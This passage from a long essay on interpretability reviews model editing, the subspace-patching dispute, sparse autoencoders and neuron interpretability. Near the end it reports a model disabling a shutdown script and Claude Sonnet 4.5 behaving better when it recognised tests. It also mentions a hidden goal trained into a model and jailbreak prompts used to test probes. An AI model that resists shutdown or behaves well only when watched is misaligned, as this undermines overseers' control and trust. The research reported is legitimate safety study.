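They tried each problem with ROME, two forms of fine-tuning, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads a change over several layers. Choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in fact forcing, a problem that has the same input and goal as tracing but little practical use. Even there, a researcher would do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle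 layer.

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the model's answer. They suggested that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, but left this for others to test.

This was a better response than blaming the test, because Hase and colleagues checked whether a closer match between the methods would restore the link. But it also removed some support for the storage account. If the account isn't contradicted when an edit succeeds at the wrong layer, then ROME's success at middle layers no longer confirms that facts are stored there. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the name matters, and ROME does work better on average when applied at that token.

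The editing tool remained useful after the argument for it failed, because an engineer can choose a layer by trying several. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a family of "locate-then-edit" methods descended from ROME. Some researchers still use the old argument. *Moir* (2026), which introduces a new editing method, traces facts through six models to justify its choice of layers.

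### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offered an explanation of why edits succeed where the fact is not stored. They developed it from a problem they had found with patching a single direction in a component's values instead of the whole component. They argued that such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route the network does not normally use.

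Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. The output would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0, so h₂ is dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in values from a run on an input of 5.

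| What she patches | h₁, h₂, h₃ afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch depends on the sum of h₁ and h₂, which is 1 in one run and 5 in the other. The patch raises the sum by 4 by adding 2 to each unit. The change to h₁ doesn't affect the output, but h₂ is now 2 and contributes 4. The researcher gets 5, just as she would by patching h₃, and might conclude that this direction carries the input.

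Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object sentences. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired output. Here the patch was meant to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The percentages below measure how much of the logit difference the patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

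| Location | Learned direction | The part that later components read | The whole location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output. Patching the whole layer had a slight opposite effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so the team objected only to uncritical use of the method.

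Patching one direction in an MLP layer changes the layer's output in nearly the same way as a rank-one edit such as ROME's. For ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the team found single-direction interventions that closely matched the edits. When the team removed the disconnected part of those directions, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that has no role in recalling the fact. This is not a flaw in the edit, which is meant to change the model, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

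### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argued that the test would reject even h₃, the direction that everyone agrees is genuine. The team included several developers of DAS and is different from the one behind the group-arithmetic proofs. Only part of h₃'s direction lies along 2h₂ + h₃, the combination that the output depends on. By the team's calculation, patching just that part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

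The calculation leaves the remaining part at less than half its original length. The test calls for patching along that part's direction, which means restoring it to full length, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that this rescaling would make the gap larger, but it removes the gap. The example doesn't support the test either, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, so removing the part that doesn't affect it leaves the same direction in both cases. In GPT-2 small, the test can distinguish between directions because the MLP layers turn 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs.

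Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard the direction in MLP layer 8 as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a task, so one that shifts half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also point out that Makelov's team trained its fact-patching directions on one pair of facts at a time, which could produce a direction that simply makes the model return "Rome". This criticism of those patches is fair, but it doesn't apply to the indirect-object directions, which the team tested on new names and templates, or to the comparison that started from ROME's own edits.

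The more basic disagreement is over whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues note that the copying network can equally be described as computing x − x + x. On this reading, the supposedly misleading direction carries a real copy of the input, which another direction normally cancels. They see this as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that both descriptions fit the small example, but doubt that language models contain such cancelling pairs in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, as that reading would require. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, which is evidence against the idea that such directions reveal something the layer has learned.

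### What would settle it

If two parts of a layer cancel in normal operation, some ordinary inputs should disrupt the cancellation and change the model's answers. If the route is instead dormant, no ordinary input should activate it. Research from 2026 provides better tools for checking this but hasn't settled the dispute.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when researchers split an internal state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In MLP layer 8, patching the learned direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%, so patching the rest must increase it by about 55%. Both sides could accept that figure and still disagree about whether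 the network uses the two parts.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also asked how much of the excess comes from training. DAS usually trains a direction to have as large an effect as possible. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. So a larger effect from a learned direction is not stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept.

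*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) created cases with a known answer by planting hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, but an unnatural internal state could activate them. The paper then trained DAS on the altered models. On a task about "he" and "she", when the planted routes involved unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those routes, so DAS will evidently use a wrong route if one is available.

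It is less clear how often unaltered models contain such a route. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on unusual neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test that kept distributed alignment search (DAS) away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Checking for unusual activity can miss routes in which every neuron stays within its normal range. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had said the problem was less likely, so the low rates don't show that patches inside MLP layers are safe.

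Some researchers have already changed their practice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches the residual stream and chooses directions by how independent they are of one another instead of by how they affect the output.

### Where facts are held, and what else an edit changes

Tracing has been more reliable for describing where information travels than for choosing where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites as Meng and colleagues in all four models it traced, including diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLP layers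 do.

The location that tracing identifies can also depend on how the fact is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third phrasing. This is only one example, but someone who relied on tracing to choose where to edit this fact would get three different layers.

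Evidence is mixed on whether locating knowledge helps with unlearning, which means making a model lose specified knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that success does not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. *CLUE* (2025), however, reports that methods using localisation preserve a model's other abilities much better than fine-tuning does. Some of that advantage might come from changing fewer parameters. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that many applications report localisation beating a random choice of parameters, which is a more direct comparison. It suggests the reason is that the circuits for factual knowledge, which consist mostly of MLP layers, move little during further training. *LACUNA* offers a way to test such claims, because it provides models built so that the parameters holding the facts are known.

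Editing one fact often does damage elsewhere in the model, which should not happen if facts sit in separate places and the edit is well aimed. *MedKIT* (2026) tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method of the same type, on medical knowledge. Both also changed related facts and weakened the models' general abilities. *FisherEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit lowered scores on programming and science questions too, while FisherEdit's own method kept them stable. *KLOD* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models forgot previous edits or got worse at other tasks as the number of edits grew.

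The damage is often worst on related topics. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biological knowledge. With all eight, accuracy fell most on topics close to the target and less on distant ones. We would expect this if related facts share internal directions, as ROME's overlap term allows. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the idea by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. Models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. Predicting the damage from an edit therefore requires knowing what else shares the edited weights, which causal tracing doesn't measure.

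## Sparse features: a research programme scaled back

Predicting what an edit will disturb would be much easier if every neuron responded to only one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for a single feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some real neurons are like this, but many respond to things that seem unrelated, and researchers call these polysemantic. The best-known one, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

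Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two attempts from 2023. In a small model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 on a 14-point scale, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. By then many researchers had stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit of a network and were looking for a better one.

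### More features than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs three features. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure a feature, a later layer multiplies the two neuron values by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer still detects both but at half strength. The scheme therefore works best when few features are present at once. The second neuron is positive for B and negative for C, even though B and C may be unrelated.

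This promising repair kept the idea that networks represent features as directions and gave up only the assumption that those directions line up with neurons. It also led to a new prediction, that a suitable method could recover clean features from the overlapping mixture.

However, polysemantic neurons alone don't establish superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. For example, a network with enough dimensions for all its features might represent them in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

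### How a sparse autoencoder learns

Researchers built sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, to find the hidden features. They call these directions latents, to distinguish them from the features the model itself may use. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the latents' strengths

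The number λ sets the penalty for using latents. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the dictionary contains P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8).

| Description of (3, 4) | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × P | 16 | 3 | 16.3 |
| 3 × P + 4 × Q | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 5 × R | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

The description using R is exact and has the smallest penalty. Training also adjusts the directions, so it favours learning R if many vectors lie along this line. A later variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

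The early results were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were which scored the latents as much more interpretable than the neurons.

But nobody had a list of a language model's true features to check the dictionary against, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in a March 2025 research update. Researchers mostly measured how well the autoencoder reproduced the model's vectors with a given number of latents, which can make an autoencoder look better than it is. If a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 10.0 when a researcher ablates a layer, but only to 2.4 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces that layer's output, the autoencoder "recovers" 95% of the loss. Yet an increase of 0.4 may make a language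 model much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### The same data, different features

If an autoencoder finds the features a model uses, two autoencoders trained on the same model and data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They also found differences between seeds in other layers, in two other language models and with a second dataset. TopK autoencoders, then the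 state of the art by the usual measure, depended more on the seed than the older kind did, even at the same level of sparsity.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's internal values but not a complete list of what the model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offered a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing the model's vectors and preserving its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

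Gerasimov and colleagues also used artificial data with known features to show how some of the instability can arise. When several features share a small space, every autoencoder may find the space but divide it differently, just as two surveyors can map the same field, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

This defence is narrower than the original claim. Researchers can expect to rediscover the important features and some of the spaces that contain the others, but a label on one unstable latent may describe an artefact of the autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that autoencoders that behave alike need not have the same features.

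### A label with silent exceptions

A latent with a sensible label can still fail to activate on some examples the label covers. Suppose a model represents an elephant by adding perpendicular "animal" and "elephant" directions, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each direction is penalised for a total strength of 2. If it instead learns one latent that points halfway between them, it can reproduce the same vector with a strength of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours using the combined latent for elephants and the "animal" latent only for other animals, such as dogs and horses.

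Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who looks at the texts that activate the "animal" latent will see only animals, give it that label, and wrongly predict that it responds to elephants. The error comes from the sparsity penalty and would occur even if the model represented animals cleanly.

### Explanations of a network that has learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, but it had tested so many regions without correcting for the number of tests that some were bound to match by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. One of their examples is that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations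 of networks whose weights are still random.

Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so an autoencoder can find a latent in it that responds to "plaintiff" and "hereby". A person reading the examples might well label the latent "legal language", although the network has not learned what a legal contract is. The label would be accurate about the text but would show nothing about what a network learns from training.

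This weakens the evidence from 2023, since a rater's approval is not a severe test if latents from an untrained network can also get it. It doesn't show that latents from trained networks are equally meaningless. Researchers can compare trained and untrained networks, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello probes. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to make such comparisons routinely, testing each explanation against a specific alternative and measuring its uncertainty.

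### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues wanted a test whose result didn't depend on anyone's judgement of what looked interpretable, so they chose the task of detecting whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. They predicted that autoencoders would help when the prompts differed from the training data. A probe that reads a few meaningful latents should capture the important concepts, while an ordinary linear probe, which reads every internal value, has more opportunity to learn accidental patterns in that data.

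They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and kept 3,850 of a different kind for the main test. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions designed to get round a model's safeguards, and the test used jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Other prompts sounded harmful but were harmless, such as a request to put a dangerous-looking sentence in capital letters. The probes took their input from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model.

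| Probe | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect, including on the new kinds of prompt |
| One latent | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 latents | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, clearly worse on new ones |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Clearly worse than on the original values for new kinds of prompt |

The team checked whether the autoencoders had seen too little conversation, but further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The probe in the last row of the table could use every value in the reconstruction, and it still performed poorly. This suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent, so using too few latents was not the only problem.

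The test favoured the ordinary probe in one respect. The team had used autoencoders to discover that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, and had removed the differences. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect brackets. But Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

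Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar result after looking for conditions in which latents ought to help, including scarce data, noisy labels and a change in the kind of input. Their probes did not consistently beat simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says it was repeatedly misled by promising results that vanished once it found a strong baseline. For steering, *Methodological disaster zone* cites AxBench, a benchmark on which autoencoders did worse than simple methods.

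### Repairs, and a different job

Some of these faults have repairs. Smith and colleagues were impressed by Matryoshka autoencoders, which seemed to make substantial progress on absorption. These autoencoders require small portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the model's vectors on their own. If a small portion contains an "animal" latent but no elephant latent, "animal" has to respond to elephants, so an elephant latent elsewhere in the dictionary can't replace it entirely. This is a better repair than raising the reconstruction score, because researchers start from a diagnosis and predict which error should become rarer.

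Defenders also point out that probes need labels. A researcher must already suspect harmful intent before she can collect examples of it, while an autoencoder can turn up something she hadn't thought of. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) credits autoencoders with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Autoencoders also helped investigators find a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

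The hidden-goal test was easier than it may sound, because the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to train the goal. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search. Finding a feature is also only the first step in explaining a model's behaviour. GPT-2 small's "cryptographic keys" direction seemed to explain its errors with "the keys", but deleting it made performance slightly worse.

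### DeepMind changes course

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they were giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They said their own result would not have been enough to justify this, but they were concerned by other teams' poor results on probing, unlearning and steering, and by how few clear successes autoencoders had against simple methods. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where the method does better.

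That is close to Meehl's argument that a theory has to earn its defence. The team kept the tool and did not rule out returning to the research, because it could not tell which flaws were permanent. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire, a start-up that studies how AI models work internally, also moved away from sparse autoencoders, towards the geometric structure of models' internal values.

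In December, Google DeepMind's team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In its new approach, "pragmatic interpretability", researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods such as prompting or probes before complicated ones. They can still explore out of curiosity, but should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether they have learned anything.

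The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Larger autoencoders kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error, and self-repair made it hard to get clean results from ablations. Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways worth studying directly. Google DeepMind also blamed its own choice of measure for slow progress in 2024. It had treated lower reconstruction error as success, though nobody knew how low the error had to be or what an autoencoder would be useful for at that point.

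Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on some existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders had not produced a better one. The DeepMind team acknowledged that the direction might itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour, but doubted that this explained the result.

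Critics thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that curiosity drives the most important discoveries and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories, and complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up". By contrast, a long-standing sceptic of the field thought the failure had been entirely foreseeable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers must beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives is whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

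DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this. It agreed that some researchers should do undirected science, though its members disagreed about how many. But it thought researchers already favour such work, and more often persist too long with an idea than abandon it too soon. The Newton example doesn't refute this, because it leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing.

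### Were the neurons clean all along?

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the anomaly that started the programme. Cammarata had helped to present that anomaly as the original evidence for superposition.

The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In another famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and supposed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. Popper's advice about stray observations applies here, because the field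 had relied a good deal on an effect that nobody had reproduced.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained network were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In small versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is a useful test between the two explanations, because under superposition we would expect a network short of neurons to combine unrelated things.

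For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. Neurons can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign separately. About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The exact numbers depend on how strong a response must be to count and on what counts as one job. Many apparent exceptions come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

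That idea could become too easy to apply, because with enough steps an ingenious person can connect almost any two things, much as Adler could fit any child to his theory of inferiority. Watching a neuron during training is a partial safeguard, since each new use should grow out of an existing one. A stricter test would mix real pairs of uses with random pairs and ask raters to tell them apart without knowing which are which.

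In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This was a fairly easy test, because the comparison was with random text. More impressively, the descriptions could guide someone in writing text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The team concedes that some neurons are polysemantic.

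Part of the earlier confusion may have come from judging neurons only by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases, though the inputs seem unrelated. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs, they found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

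Sceptics doubted that this brings researchers much closer to understanding whole models. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire work but judged it against the field's original aims, which included predicting harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet.

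inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about weak neurons on 23 open models. The question was how many neurons each model needs per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
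| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, but even someone with a perfect description of every neuron would need to combine hundreds of thousands of them to account for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model.

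### What remains of superposition

If Cammarata is right, part of the original anomaly came from a faulty network design and inadequate tools. Superposition then loses some of its best-known evidence, and researchers have less reason to replace neurons with a learned dictionary. Neurons also avoid the seed problem, since everyone who studies the same model finds the same ones.

Even if every neuron in GPT-2 small has one clear job, many of the neurons' outputs must still overlap in the residual stream. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream, which has 768 dimensions. At most 768 vectors can be perpendicular to one another in that space. Attention heads add further vectors to the same sum. A researcher who looks only at the total still has to work out what is in it, which is the problem sparse autoencoders were meant to solve.

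She may now have a better way to do it by tracing the total back to the neurons and heads that produced it. Clean neurons would therefore undermine the claim that superposition makes neurons unreadable, but not the narrower claim that information overlaps in the residual stream.

### Can a useless explanation be true?

Neurons have the same practical limit as the latents meant to replace them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are still real parts of the model, so doing worse than a trained classifier can't, by itself, show that latents are unreal.

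The reverse also holds. As ROME showed, a tool can go on working after the story that came with it has failed.

Practical usefulness is evidence about an explanation when the explanation predicted it. Smith and colleagues expected a few latents to work well on new prompts because they thought latents might approximate the concepts the model uses. Their prediction also assumed that harmful intent is one of those concepts, or a combination of only a few. As they recognised, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case an autoencoder could work properly and still be outperformed. The failure is therefore evidence against the assumptions taken together, but only weak evidence against superposition.

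The probe on the reconstruction supports a more definite conclusion. If the autoencoder had preserved everything relevant to the task, that probe should have done about as well as one on the original values. It did worse, which is good evidence that this autoencoder had not captured all the information in the layer. That conclusion comes from comparing two versions of the same internal values, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted a detector of harmful prompts.

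DeepMind's proxy tasks can include tests like this, because the team also counts predicting the effect of a particular intervention as a proxy task. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that a clearer prompt would fix the problem, and the model always complied once they stated that shutdown took priority. Someone who believed that the model was protecting itself would have had reason to expect it to keep resisting. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent was a better detector, but it gave researchers no comparable reason to prefer one account of how Gemma recognises a harmful request over another.

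## What the cases share, and whether standard tests can refute an account

The seven cases involve different networks and methods, but researchers responded to them in similar ways.

| Case | Failed prediction | Who found it, and when | What they blamed | Response | New prediction, and result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect objects: knockout | Ablating the name movers will wreck performance | The account's authors, in the same paper | The assumption that no other head takes over | Patched with eight backup heads | None from the patch. Four years later, a formula for the later heads' responses held for seven of ten |
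| Indirect objects: new sentences | The model will have no preference when both names repeat | The authors in part, then outsiders after two to four years | The ablation, then missing parts | Narrowed to a list of heads, later enlarged | The object in the sentence can cause errors. Held in selected cases |
| Induction heads | Three steps explain copying, and copying explains most in-context learning | Outsiders, in the same year and after three years | Oversimplified steps, then two meanings of "in-context learning" | Refined, then narrowed | Models with another way to copy will have fewer induction heads. Held |
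| Othello | A linear probe will recover the board | The team that trained the network, years after others proposed the hypothesis | The labels "black" and "white" | Rescued the next year with new labels | Edits along the new directions will change the predicted moves. Held |
| Group arithmetic | Networks add with a clock, or multiply matrices | Outsiders, in the same year | The accounts themselves | Replaced | The new account will guarantee the accuracy of trained networks. Held for about half |
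| Stored facts | Edits will work best where tracing locates the fact | Outsiders, after a year | The kind of edit, then the link between tracing and editing | Account narrowed, tool kept | Some edits work through dormant pathways. Supported but disputed |
| Sparse features | A few latents will detect harmful intent best on new prompts | A team that worked on the method, after about two years | Too little chat data, then the method | Programme scaled back | A redesigned autoencoder will have less feature absorption. Apparently held |

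Outsiders found most of these failures. The clearest exception is Wang and colleagues, who published their own failed knockout. But "outsider" is a loose term in a field this small. Wattenberg co-wrote both the paper that reported the Othello anomaly and the one that resolved it, and Nanda co-wrote papers in at least four of the seven cases.

When an account made a wrong prediction, researchers usually tested the assumption they blamed. They did so for the name movers, Othello, stored facts and sparse features, though in the last two cases that assumption explained at most part of the failure. The main exception is dropout, which Wang and colleagues blamed but left for others to test.

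New predictions came more slowly than repairs, and often from someone other than the person who made the repair. The Othello case is the best counterexample, because Nanda and colleagues both proposed the new labels and tested what followed from them. It is also the only case where the repaired account still covered everything the original did.

Researchers narrowed their accounts more often than they abandoned them. They replaced whole accounts only in group arithmetic, where they had the better rivals that Lakatos thought scientists should wait for. Accounts may also survive because researchers get little credit for announcing that their own account is wrong when they have nothing to put in its place.

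We can't infer from the table how often mechanistic accounts fail. An account that failed before publication usually goes unreported, and one that nobody retested can't appear in the table. Researchers also return to famous results, so two of the seven rows concern one circuit in GPT-2 small. Failures with a clear resolution are easier to write up, so rescues like Othello's are probably overrepresented in the literature.

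Most of these accounts failed in experiments designed to test them. Only the three-step account of induction heads failed by scoring low on a general-purpose metric for whole explanations. This raises the question of whether routine tests could have shown that the others were wrong.

### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices researchers make when measuring faithfulness. They include whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and which text positions to ablate. In seven published studies, no two teams made all the same choices.

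They then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which had a faithfulness of 87% by Wang and colleagues' method.

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate single connections instead of whole heads | Rises to a median well above 100% |
| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Falls |
| Ablate at every position in the sentence | Falls |
| Compute the averages over more sentences | Rises |
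| Use only sentences in which the right name comes second | Rises |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Rises |

The last change can alter the score substantially, though it looks minor. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first and then dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. A sentence on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can produce a very large percentage, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands.

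The first change raises the most doubt about the original account. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions comes closest to testing their claim.

Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out. When the team used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automated methods all found it perfectly.

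Because so many methods are legitimate, a researcher who gets a disappointing score can usually find another method that gives a better one. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, a web page that proposes standard verdicts on published mechanisms, classes the claim that the indirect-object circuit is sufficient as "disconfirmed" because the result depends on mean ablation. That verdict seems too strong if the two ablations test different claims, but the page is right that the claim should name the method.

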